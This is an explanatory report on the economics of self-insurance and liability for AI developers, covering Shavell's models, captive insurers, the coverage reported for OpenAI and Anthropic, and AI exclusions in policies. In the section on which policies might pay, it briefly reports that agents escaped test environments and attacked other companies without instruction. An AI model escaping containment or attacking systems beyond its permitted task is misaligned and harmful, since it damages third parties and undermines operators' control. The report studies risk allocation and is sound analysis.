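# Does self-insurance make AI developers bear more or less of the risk they create?

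## What self-insurance is and how liability is meant to make a developer careful

Under liability insurance, an insurer pays the damages that its customer owes to other people. A company without enough insurance pays for the uncovered harm it causes from its own funds, which the insurance trade calls self-insurance, or retention. This matters for developers of the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because the largest AI companies struggle to buy as much cover as they want. Some have considered setting investors' money aside for claims instead, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026), and Anthropic is reportedly paying part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself.

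People disagree about whether self-insurance is good or bad for safety. Some argue that a developer that pays for its own accidents has the strongest reason to prevent them, because it bears the whole loss. Others answer that a self-insured developer avoids the inspections, conditions and prices that an outside insurer would impose. An outside insurer is one that the developer does not own and that loses its own money when it pays a claim. A third concern is bankruptcy, because a company can pay only what it has, and its own funds may never cover all the risk it creates. All three views rest on the same economic account of why liability makes anyone careful.

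### Why a liable firm takes care

A firm that sells an AI system collects the revenue, but some of the accidents the system causes harm strangers. If those strangers have no claim against the firm, a firm concerned only with profit has no reason to spend money protecting them. Liability makes the firm pay for the victims' losses. Economists use the term internalization for the degree to which the party that creates a risk bears its expected cost and so takes it into account. Expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 million has an expected cost of $1 million a year.

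*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) sets out the standard model. Let x be the firm's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident causes. The social aim is to minimize the sum of spending on care and expected harm, x + p(x)h. This sum is lowest when one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. Any further care would cost more than the harm it prevents, while a firm that spends less is passing up precautions that would save more than they cost. If the firm must pay h every time it causes an accident, its own expected cost is also x + p(x)h, so a firm concerned only with money chooses the right level of care without anyone telling it what that level is.

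This rule is called strict liability. Courts more often apply the negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the court. If the court sets the standard at the best level of care, the firm will meet it to avoid paying at all. But to apply negligence, a judge must work out how much care was worth taking and how much the firm took, as well as observing the harm, which is all that strict liability requires. Mistakes about either level of care can lead firms to choose the wrong one, sometimes taking too much care.

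Economists also separate a firm's care level, which is how much precaution it takes, from its activity level, which is how much of the risky thing it does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), a study of insurance for AI developers, uses the example of driving, where care is how cautiously someone drives each mile and activity is how many miles they drive. For an AI developer, testing a model before release would count as care, while the number of models it releases and the scale on which it runs them would count as activity. Strict liability affects both, because the firm can expect to pay more damages with each extra unit of activity. Under negligence, a firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when it decides how far to expand. Shavell points out that the same problem arises with any conduct that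 courts would find hard to write into a standard of care, such as research and development.

Liability is an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives, and ordinary accident insurance could compensate victims for much less. The case for liability therefore rests largely on making people more careful, so it is important to know what weakens the link between doing harm and paying for it.

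### What weakens the incentive

Insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful that liability creates. When someone else will pay for a loss, the party that could prevent it has less reason to do so, a problem economists call moral hazard. Shavell notes that this worry delayed the sale of liability insurance for decades in many countries, and that the Soviet Union did not allow such insurance at all.

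Insurers can counter moral hazard in three ways. They can use risk-based pricing, which sets each customer's premium by that customer's own expected losses, so that safer conduct lowers the premium. They can practise loss control, which covers inspections, advice and conditions for cover. They can also leave part of each loss with the customer. How well these methods work depends on how much the insurer knows. In Shavell's model, an insurer that can observe care charges a premium of p(x)h, so the customer's total cost is again x + p(x)h and the customer takes the right amount of care. An insurer that cannot observe care will typically sell only partial cover, and the customer tends to take less care than it should. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance likewise tends to improve incentives if insurers can observe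 precautions and to dilute them if they cannot. Trout uses the term "net regulatory effect" for cases where an insurer's discipline reduces harm by more than the moral hazard of its cover adds.

The firm's ability to pay is the other weak point. Under limited liability, a company's shareholders lose at most what they invested, however much the company owes. If the harm exceeds everything the company has, the victims cannot collect the rest from its shareholders. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay in full for the harm it may cause. A company that pays all its ordinary bills on time can still be judgment-proof against one very large accident.

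In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that a party with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes it liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes it liable for $30,000, since it loses $30,000 either way. Limited assets can therefore lead a party to take on activities that are too risky, as well as to take too little care. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on safety. Such parties also have less reason to buy insurance. If the party with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of its premium would pay for losses it would never otherwise bear.

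### The forms that self-insurance takes

In this report, as in the insurance trade, "self-insurance" is about who pays for a loss. Since a 1972 article by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, economists have also used the word for spending that makes a loss smaller if it happens, such as buying a home safe, and "self-protection" for spending that makes a loss less likely, such as buying a burglar alarm. A developer that builds a fast way to shut down a misbehaving model is self-insuring in Ehrlich and Becker's sense, but not in the sense used here if an outside insurer pays for all its accidents.

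The simplest way to self-insure is to set nothing aside and pay claims as they come due. A more cautious company puts fixed sums into a reserve. This makes it more likely to have the cash when a claim arrives, but the money is still its own. American tax law reflects this. A company can deduct an insurance premium as a business expense, but it can deduct money held in a reserve only once a loss occurs and it pays the money out.

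A company can also cover the first part of each loss itself and buy insurance for the rest, through either a deductible or a self-insured retention. IRMI's *self-insured retention (SIR)*, an insurance-trade definition, illustrates the difference with a $100,000 claim. Under a policy with a $25,000 deductible, the insurer pays the full $100,000 and then bills the customer for $25,000. Under a policy with a $25,000 retention, the customer pays the first $25,000, including legal defence, before the insurer pays anything. The customer bears $25,000 of the loss either way. Insurance that covers only losses above a stated amount is called excess cover, and that amount is its attachment point.

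The most elaborate form is the pure captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its own parent company or group. A captive has a licence, policies and premiums like an ordinary insurer, but *Captive Insurance Companies*, a briefing from the association of US state insurance regulators (NAIC), describes captives as essentially a form of self-insurance. About 90% of Fortune 500 companies have captives. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, expects the major AI companies to use pure captives for catastrophic risks that outside insurers will not cover.

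A tax case shows why a captive counts as self-insurance. Clougherty Packing Company, a meat packer, carried part of its workers' compensation risk itself until 1978, when it bought a policy for the whole risk from an unrelated insurer, Fremont. Fremont then passed the first $100,000 of every claim, together with 92% of the premium, to Lombardy, a captive subsidiary that Clougherty had set up with $1 million and that insured nobody else. Clougherty deducted the premiums from its taxable income. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Clougherty Packing Company v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Judge Reinhardt (1987) held that it could not deduct the part that reached Lombardy, because insurance means shifting a risk to someone else and spreading it among many, and Clougherty had not shifted this one. Reinhardt also defended the tax authority's reasoning that the premiums had stayed within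 one "economic family", so the people who suffered the loss also paid for it.

A captive still faces more outside scrutiny than money set aside in a bank account. Vermont, which has more captives than any other US state, requires a pure captive by statute to keep at least $250,000 in capital, and the state's commissioner may demand more depending on the business the captive writes. An applicant for a licence must also give the commissioner evidence about its assets, its managers and the loss prevention programmes of the companies it will insure. The commissioner therefore looks at safety, if only to judge whether the captive can meet its obligations, and the file normally stays confidential. A mutual, which is an insurer owned by the firms it insures, differs from a captive on the point that decided the Clougherty case, because when one member has an accident, the other members lose money.

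### One precaution, four arrangements

Suppose that a developer runs a 1% risk each year of causing $10 billion of harm to other people, which is roughly what Trout estimates the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost worldwide. A precaution, such as a team that tests and monitors every model, would cost $30 million a year and halve the risk to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $100 million a year to $50 million, so the precaution is worth its cost. Whether the developer takes it depends on how much of the $50 million saving goes to the developer. This example assumes strict liability, courts that always trace the harm to its source, and managers who consider only expected cost.

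(a) The developer is self-insured and can pay the full $10 billion. The precaution costs $30 million a year and cuts its expected annual loss from $100 million to $50 million. Its total expected cost falls from $100 million to $80 million, so it takes the precaution.

(b) The developer has full insurance at a flat premium, which stays the same whatever the developer does. The precaution would cost it $30 million a year and save it nothing, so the developer does not take it. An insurer that expects this will charge at least $100 million a year, the expected loss of a careless customer. The developer will then pay at least $20 million a year more than it would have spent on care and accidents together in case (a). A policy that left part of the loss with the developer could restore the incentive. Each $1 billion that the developer retains makes the precaution worth $5 million a year to it,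 so it would have to retain more than $6 billion for the precaution to be worth more than it costs.

(c) The developer has full insurance, and the premium depends on what the developer does. If the insurer lowers the premium by the whole $50 million saving, the developer takes the precaution and pays $80 million, as in case (a): $50 million for the premium and $30 million for the precaution. But the insurer may be unable to verify the team's work, or may doubt that it does much good, and lower the premium by only half of the saving, $25 million. Taking the precaution would then leave the developer $5 million a year worse off, so it does not take it. The precaution saves the developer money only if the insurer passes on more than 60% of the saving.

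(d) The developer is self-insured but has only $4 billion to lose. If the accident happens, it loses the $4 billion and its victims go without the other $6 billion. The precaution would cut the developer's own expected loss from $40 million a year to $20 million, but it costs $30 million, so the developer does not take it. Its activity level is also too high. Suppose the business earns $60 million a year before any accident costs. Even when run carefully, it does more harm than good, because the precaution and the remaining expected harm total $80 million. But the developer expects to lose only $40 million, so it expects a profit of $20 million a year. It also won't voluntarily buy full insurance, which would bring its yearly costs to $80 million even with the best pricing in case (c).

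| Case | Who pays for the $10 billion harm | Developer's yearly saving from the $30 million precaution | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The developer, in full | $50 million | Yes |
| (b) | An insurer, at a flat premium | Nothing | No |
| (c), full credit | An insurer, whose premium falls by the whole saving | $50 million | Yes |
| (c), half credit | An insurer, whose premium falls by half the saving | $25 million | No |
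| (d) | The developer up to $4 billion; victims bear the rest | $20 million | No |

These results depend partly on the assumptions. If victims could prove their case only half the time, even the developer in case (a) would save just $25 million and would refuse the precaution, unless courts doubled the damages to make up for it, as Shavell recommends in such situations. Under the negligence rule, the shortfall in case (d) would be less severe, because a developer that took proper care would not be liable at all.

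### Which case each view has in mind

People who would rather see developers carry their own losses treat case (a) as typical of self-insured developers, and case (b) as what would replace it if they bought insurance. The sceptics Trout describes think that buying cover creates moral hazard by default, and that an insurer's efforts at control only mitigate a problem the insurance created. Trout also reports that Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that encourages firms to reduce their risks. That corresponds to the flat premium of case (b), or to case (c) with too small a credit. But their claim is about insured developers, and someone can accept it without believing that self-insured ones are careful.

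Advocates of outside insurance expect case (c), with a premium or conditions of cover that closely follow the developer's conduct. They must also doubt that a self-insured developer behaves as in case (a), even if it can pay for all the harm it causes. In the example, insurance can at best match the $80 million that the careful developer reaches alone, and Trout accepts that insurers cannot improve on a firm that already faces the right incentives and sees its risks clearly. He thinks AI developers are far from that position because they are racing each other for market share, competitors get much of the benefit of their safety research, and their founders tend to be overconfident about rare disasters. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, which did not fund the research.

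People who stress limited liability see the typical self-insured developer as the one in case (d), which has less to lose than the harm it could cause. Trout names Gabriel Weil as a proponent of the view that this problem, called judgment-proofness, is the main distortion in the AI industry. Trout argued the same in earlier work but now gives more weight to competition and psychology, partly because the richest developers could pay a very large claim. If Weil is right, the important comparison is between the harm a developer could cause and the money its victims could collect.

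## How much of their own liability AI developers carry today

AI developers rarely publish their insurance policies, so outsiders rely mainly on press reports, one very large settlement and the documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public. This evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic have some insurance, but much less than they could owe if the biggest claims against them succeed.

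### OpenAI's insurance and its talks about a captive

The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the policy, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person told the newspaper that the amount was significantly lower, according to a Reuters summary by Dey. The sources all agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from a series of multibillion-dollar lawsuits. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

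OpenAI turned to the insurance broker Aon. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the Financial Times that insurers broadly lack enough capacity for companies that build AI models. Capacity is the amount insurers are willing and able to put at risk. OpenAI also considered setting aside investors' money for claims and discussed creating a captive, an insurer it would own, but the newspaper did not report a decision. A captive would bring in outside money only if it bought reinsurance, which is cover that one insurer buys from another.

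OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors by then, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so even the higher figure for its cover was only 0.5% of the money raised. That figure is more than a year old but is still the best guide available, and *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats it. OpenAI will have to tell investors more when it lists on the stock market, which Parekh expects in 2027 (*AI*, a 2026 newsletter post).

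### What Anthropic has told investors

Before an American company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, usually an S-1, that describes the risks to investors. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on October 26, 2026. Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company disclosed that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the liabilities AI incidents could create. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* that the company also warned that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident.

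The mention of the whole industry matters because large companies usually buy insurance in layers. One insurer pays the first part of a loss, another pays the next part, and so on, which lets a company insure a risk too big for any single insurer. But CSIS reports that specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, so a developer that wanted $1.5 billion of cover would need at least 30 of them.

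Shareholders can sue over risks a company failed to disclose, so companies have reason to write broad warnings in an S-1. A warning that cover "may" be insufficient is therefore weak evidence about the size of the gap, though it is consistent with what Kalinich said a year earlier about the market as a whole.

Anthropic also disclosed that it has given uncapped indemnities, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). An indemnity is a promise to pay claims that third parties bring against a customer. For example, a developer might promise to pay if a copyright owner sues a business for publishing text that the developer's model wrote. Without a cap, the developer is in effect insuring its customers, and its exposure grows with its sales.

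Other contract terms reduce the liability developers carry. CSIS notes that AI vendors cap their liability, which shifts the remaining risk to the businesses that use their models and then to consumers. The same contract can cap the developer's liability for the customer's own lost profits but not for third-party claims. Losses passed to customers this way are not self-insured, because the developer never pays them.

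### The authors' settlement

The clearest example of a retained loss is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who sued over pirated copies of their books. A federal judge in California gave it preliminary approval in September 2025. Dey, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic was using some of its own funds to cover potential settlements. A year later, Sellers, citing Anthropic's S-1, reported that the company's insurance had not fully paid for the settlement. CSIS goes further and describes the $1.5 billion as coming from Anthropic's balance sheet. Anthropic bore part of the loss itself, but how much its insurers contributed is unclear.

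Anthropic is still paying its $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Its stock market listing in November 2026 made the last $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). The settlement's administrators scheduled the first payments to authors for the week of November 23, at about $2,200 per book. That is roughly 70% of each award, which is consistent with the last $450 million being 30% of the total.

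The settlement shows that a developer can absorb a loss five times as large as the highest figure reported for OpenAI's insurance cover. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and the settlement was a little over 1% of that. But the loss came from a decision about how to obtain training data, so it is weak evidence of how a developer would pay for a serious accident. Anthropic may also face more copyright claims. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that courts have not authoritatively resolved how copyright law applies to training AI models.

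### Which policies might pay for harm from AI

Companies buy several kinds of liability insurance, and a claim about AI might fall under any of them or under none. The codes in the last column refer to standard exclusions that insurers can add to a policy.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Example involving AI | AI exclusions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability, Coverage A | Injury to other people and damage to their property | A family sues over a death that it blames on a chatbot | CG 40 47 and, for products, CG 35 08 |
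| General liability, Coverage B | "Personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation | A chatbot falsely accuses a real person of a crime | CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses from a faulty product or service | A coding agent deletes a customer's records | Some insurers have begun to add them |
| Cyber | Hacking and data breaches | An AI agent breaks into another company's network | Many policies do not mention AI |

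Copyright claims over training data do not fit neatly into any row. Standard general liability policies cover copyright infringement only in the company's own advertising, which does not include training a model.

The scenario in the last row has already happened. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies without instruction (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). An agent may also do damage using access that someone deliberately gave it, which makes it hard to say whether a policy written with human hackers in mind should pay.

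### The exclusions that insurers have added

Until recently, most liability policies did not mention AI, so insurers covered AI losses they had never priced. Lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*. The chief executive of Testudo, an AI insurance start-up, told S&P Global that many insurers do not know they could be exposed to lawsuits like those blaming ChatGPT for users' suicides.

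In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for any injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons explains that ISO defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-based learning system or model trained on data that can create content such as text, images or code. Jergler (2026) reports in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that CG 40 48 removes only Coverage B, and that CG 35 08 applies to policies that cover harm from a company's products and finished work.

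CG 40 47 would remove nearly all the cover that matters to OpenAI or Anthropic. Their policies would still pay if a visitor slipped in the lobby, but would cover hardly any harm that their models caused. A building firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters would lose only a small part of its cover.

Regulators have mostly let insurers use such exclusions. CSIS cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damages by April 2026. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year. Insurers with approval do not necessarily use the exclusions, and in July 2026 Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers were still evaluating their options.

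Some insurers have since added AI exclusions to their policies. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August and found no replacement product from state-licensed ("admitted") insurers. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through errors and omissions policies as well as general liability. But most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September, according to a think-tank report described by Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. A company with such a policy may be covered, but may have to argue with its insurer to get paid.

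Some people in the industry think broad exclusions are a mistake. Saini reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and pointed out that there had been very few claims so far. Marsh has a commercial interest, since it makes money by arranging cover that clients find worth buying.

Almost all of this evidence concerns ordinary businesses that use AI, so it is weaker evidence about developers, whose policies brokers often negotiate individually. The exclusions could still affect developers indirectly, because a customer whose insurer won't pay has more reason to make a claim against the company that built the model. Trout notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, so even a developer whose policies contain no AI exclusion may lack cover for the worst accidents.

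### Retention by choice and for lack of cover

A company may keep a risk because it prefers to, or because nobody will insure it. Keeping the risk is evidence of how safe the company considers itself only in the first case.

Suppose a developer wants $500 million of cover. An insurer thinks there is a 2% chance each year of a loss that size, so it expects to pay $10 million a year and charges $12 million. A developer that puts its own risk at 1% expects to lose $5 million a year and may prefer to keep the risk. A developer that puts its risk at 4% expects to lose $20 million and will want the policy. Outsiders can learn something from who buys the policy, but if no insurer offers it, both developers keep the risk and outsiders can't tell which one expects larger losses.

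Even when a company freely chooses not to buy insurance, that choice may not show how much of its own risk it bears. A company with few assets may refuse a policy because victims would bear most of the loss anyway, and a very rich one may refuse because it can easily afford the loss.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic mainly couldn't get enough cover, at least for the largest losses. OpenAI got cover through a broker, but every source thought it far too small, and the reports mention investors' money and a captive insurer only after that. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to insure it. Price may still have played a part, because a company that cannot find "enough" insurance may have turned down additional cover as too expensive. The reports also mostly concern losses above the companies' cover, and either company might have chosen to pay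 the first part of each claim itself.

A $50 million insurance policy could cover most of what a small start-up with a few business customers is likely to owe, though it is tiny compared with the claims against OpenAI. If such a start-up goes without insurance, it may be saving money on premiums.

The evidence about how large technology groups such as Google, Microsoft and Meta insure themselves is indirect. Copyright owners have sued Microsoft and Meta as well as OpenAI, but the reports on OpenAI and Anthropic do not describe the larger groups' insurance. Large companies often choose to retain ordinary losses, which is one reason captives are so common among them. Their risks are already spread over a big business, so they have less need of an insurer to spread them further. Trout notes that many still buy insurance, and says they do so for the services that come with it, such as handling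 claims and preventing losses. A technology group that carries its own everyday AI losses therefore probably does so by choice. For a catastrophe, it would face the same shortage of insurance capacity as Anthropic.

A developer that retains a risk pays the same amount when something goes wrong whether or not it wanted insurance, so even one that would rather have been insured may have a strong reason to prevent accidents.

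## The case that carrying its own losses makes a developer more careful

A developer that carries its own losses keeps everything it saves by preventing an accident. If the developer buys insurance, the insurer gets part of that saving unless it lowers the premium by the same amount. People who favour self-insurance doubt that insurers lower premiums enough, so they expect an insured developer to spend less on safety.

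Doubts like these are older than liability insurance, which reached the United States in the 1880s. *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (Abraham, 2005) quotes an objection in an 1823 treatise to any contract protecting a man from the consequences of his own negligence. Fifty years later the US Supreme Court quoted a judge who blamed increasing accidents on a rule that let transport companies contract out of their duty of care to passengers. By the end of the century courts had come to see buying liability insurance as responsible, and they recognized that an insurer could charge riskier customers more. Economists later showed how much the effect of insurance on care depends on whether insurers know enough to do this.

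### When the insurer cannot see how careful its customer is

Shavell set out the standard theory of moral hazard in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979), which covers both insurers that can observe a policyholder's care and insurers that cannot. In *On Liability and Insurance* (1982), he examined how insurance changes the incentives that liability creates.

As before, x is the developer's spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm it causes. Suppose that the developer buys cover for an amount q of that harm and pays the remaining h − q itself. An insurer that cannot observe x has to charge the same premium, π, however much the developer spends on care. The developer's expected cost is then:

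x + π + p(x)(h − q)

Care can reduce only the last term. With full cover, q equals h, so the last term is zero and the developer does best by spending nothing on care. With no cover, there is no premium and the expression becomes x + p(x)h, the total society wants to minimize.

By the same expression, a precaution that costs c and lowers the probability of an accident by d pays for itself only when the developer retains more than c/d in losses. The $6 billion retention in the earlier example comes from this formula.

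*On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) gives a smaller example. A precaution costs $1,000 and reduces the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%, so it prevents $3,000 of expected harm. An injurer with $60,000 of cover still bears $40,000 of the loss, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by $1,200, which is more than the precaution costs. The table compares this policy with full cover and no cover. The last column assumes that the insurer adds a 20% margin to the premium.

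| Cover | Takes the precaution? | Premium without a margin | Total expected cost | Total with a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| $60,000 | Yes | $4,200 | $8,000 | $8,840 |
| $100,000 | No | $10,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |

Shavell's injurer is a person with $150,000 who dislikes risk. If the insurer charges no margin, the $60,000 policy is the best of the three for that person, because it costs no more on average than going without insurance and greatly reduces the person's loss in an accident.

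A large company is in a different position. Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral, meaning they care about their expected cost and not about how much their losses vary from year to year. For such a firm, the $60,000 policy is no better than having no insurance, and any margin the insurer adds makes it worse. This is a strong argument for self-insurance by a company the size of Google, at least for losses it can easily afford. If its insurer could not observe how careful the company was, insurance would cost it money and might make it less careful, while protecting it from a risk it hardly minded bearing.

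The argument is weaker under the negligence rule. If courts applied that rule perfectly, nobody would want insurance for careless conduct, because it would cost more than taking care. Shavell's injurer would have to pay $10,000 for such a policy, but could avoid liability by spending $1,000 on the precaution. In practice, courts make mistakes and companies cannot fully control their employees, so even firms that try to be careful have a reason to buy insurance. Danzon, in *Liability and liability insurance for medical malpractice*, finds that when courts make errors and legal defence is costly, the best policy is unlikely to include an automatic deductible. This finding about malpractice suggests that moral hazard does not always justify leaving part of the loss with the policyholder.

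### When the insurer can see it

An insurer that can observe how much care a developer takes can charge a premium equal to its expected payout, p(x)q, where p(x) is the probability of harm at care level x and q is the amount insured. The q then cancels out of the developer's total cost, so the developer takes the right amount of care whether it insures all of the harm, part of it or none.

Shavell notes that an insurer can investigate after an accident and refuse to pay if the customer failed to take the care that the policy required. A developer insured this way has the same incentive to take care as one the insurer watches all year, as long as the insurer can establish what happened.

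Shavell's theory therefore supports self-insurance only where insurers know too little. Even then, he does not conclude that governments should ban liability insurance. A ban would make injurers more careful, but it would also take away protection they value, and in his basic model victims receive full compensation either way. He sees a possible case for a ban if insurers cannot monitor injurers and injurers already have too little reason to take care, for example because they often escape liability.

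Real insurers usually see part of what their customers do. Suppose the insurer notices a share s of any improvement in safety and lowers the premium accordingly. A precaution that lowers the probability of an accident by d is worth d[h − (1 − s)q] to the developer, where h is the developer's loss from an accident and q is the amount insured. If the loss is fully insured and s is one half, the developer receives half of the benefit. A developer that retains the whole loss receives all of it, even if nobody outside the company learns of the precaution. Supporters of self-insurance therefore need to show only that s is well below one for AI developers, which is easier than showing that insurers see nothing.

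### What a developer knows about its own systems

A developer knows which tests its staff ran before a launch, which ones they cut short and what worried them about the results, while an insurer sees what the developer chooses or agrees to show it. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, lists things an insurer would struggle to judge in advance, including the quality of a developer's safety evaluations and its ability to withdraw a faulty model. Models also change quickly, and there is little data on past losses. According to the memo, even capable insurers may fall back on rough measures such as revenue, sector and basic checklists.

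It gives the example of two AI labs that an insurer places in the same price tier, although only one tests its models thoroughly and releases them in stages. The safer lab pays too much and the riskier lab pays too little. More importantly for safety, neither lab would pay less if it improved in ways the insurer does not measure. A lab could respond by moving money from useful precautions to ones that are easy to display. The memo also predicts that some insured developers will do this.

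Timing also weakens the premium's effect. Trout points out that any reduction in risk after an insurer has issued a policy benefits the insurer. The developer gets a lower premium only at its next renewal, and only if the insurer has noticed the improvement by then. A self-insured developer that discovers a dangerous flaw the day after launch lowers its own expected losses as soon as it fixes the flaw.

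Supporters of self-insurance also object that the insurer's margin reduces the reward for taking precautions. The margin is a good reason for a large company not to buy cover it doesn't need, but a weaker reason to think that insurance makes the company less careful. If an insurer that can observe care charges 20% more than it expects to pay in claims, Shavell's $1,000 precaution lowers the premium for full cover by $3,600 instead of $3,000, so the customer has even more reason to take it. The margin weakens the incentive only when the insurer keeps part of the saving as extra profit instead of passing it on through a lower premium. Insurers can do this more easily when a developer has few alternatives, as OpenAI and Anthropic probably do.

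Moral hazard also tends to be worse in liability insurance than in insurance on the customer's own life or property. Trout points out that people have a reason to protect themselves from harm that money cannot repair, even when an insurer would pay the bill. People with health insurance, for example, still do not want to be ill. When an AI system injures a stranger, the developer does not suffer the injury, so liability may be its main financial reason to prevent it. Parsons, in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance*, adds that liability insurance can change the behaviour of claimants and courts, which makes losses harder for insurers to predict. The less accurately an insurer can predict losses, the less its premium reflects the value of a developer's care.

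The memo describes how moral hazard might affect an insured AI lab. Staff might test only for obvious attacks, collect too little data to notice problems after a launch, and release more autonomous models sooner. After an incident, the lab might be slower to fix or restrict the model because the insurer shares the cost of delay. These are predictions rather than observations, and the memo argues that insurers can counter moral hazard with pricing, oversight and cost-sharing. Trout notes that moral hazard grows with a policy's limit, so a developer with cover for only a small part of its potential losses has little opportunity to become careless at an insurer's expense.

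### Whether deductibles count for insurance or against it

Advocates of outside insurance often list deductibles among the tools insurers use to make customers careful. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz objected to this in a 2022 article on the limits of regulation by insurance. As Trout reports their argument, a deductible is an absence of insurance, so it should not count as a way of controlling the moral hazard that insurance creates.

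Suppose a developer buys $300 million of cover above a retention of $25 million, and works hard to avoid accidents that would cost it $10 million. The insurer pays nothing for those accidents, so the developer's incentive to avoid them comes from having to pay for them itself. If Abraham and Schwarcz are right, supporters of self-insurance can credit it for the developer's care and ask why the retention should stop at $25 million.

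Trout accepts that they have a point but calls their description misleading, because small deductibles can have an outsized effect. Care does not rise in exact proportion to the share of the loss people bear. A small payment may be enough to push them past the threshold at which they start paying attention, or to stop competing policyholders from cutting precautions in a race to the bottom. Trout cites the RAND Health Insurance Experiment as evidence, but it studied how much medical care people use when they pay part of the price, which is quite different from how a company manages catastrophic risk.

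The simple model partly supports both sides. In Shavell's example, the $1,000 precaution is worth taking only if the injurer retains more than $33,333 of the loss, so a $5,000 deductible would not encourage it. But an equally effective $100 precaution would be worth taking if the injurer retained more than $3,333. Small deductibles can therefore encourage cheap precautions, such as keeping proper records, but not expensive ones, such as delaying a launch for six months of further testing.

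A developer with a small retention also has no financial reason to limit the damage from an accident once the loss has passed the retention. With a $25 million retention and $300 million of cover, a $30 million accident and a $300 million accident both cost it the same $25 million. A self-insured developer has a financial reason to limit the damage as long as it has money left to lose.

If a modest retention brings most of the benefit, a developer could keep enough of each loss to stay careful and insure the rest. Trout's reply would then weaken the case for a developer carrying all of its losses itself.

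### The conditions for full internalization

Carrying all of its own losses gives a developer the right incentive only if four conditions hold. The developer must be able to pay for the harm it causes, courts must hold it liable for that harm, it must estimate the risk correctly, and its decision-makers must act in the company's interest.

Small failures can have a large combined effect because they multiply. Shavell's $1,000 precaution prevents $3,000 of expected harm. Suppose the company could pay for only three-quarters of the harm, and its victims would win their case three-quarters of the time. Suppose also that it thinks the precaution is three-quarters as effective as it really is, and its managers give the company's future losses three-quarters of the weight they give to the cost of care today. The precaution is then worth about $949 to the people deciding ($3,000 multiplied by three-quarters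 four times), so they reject it, although it would prevent expected harm worth three times its cost.

People who stress limited liability deny that the company can pay. One reply is that a bankrupt company's owners lose more than its current assets. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the owners also lose the profits the company would have earned later. If accidents are the main threat to the company's survival, it may take even more care than is best for society. But if weak profits are the main threat, it may take less care than we would expect from its limited assets alone, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. The reply therefore works better for a profitable developer than for one that is running out of cash. It also fails if the owners expect the government to rescue the company, because the company does not really retain a loss that taxpayers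 will cover.

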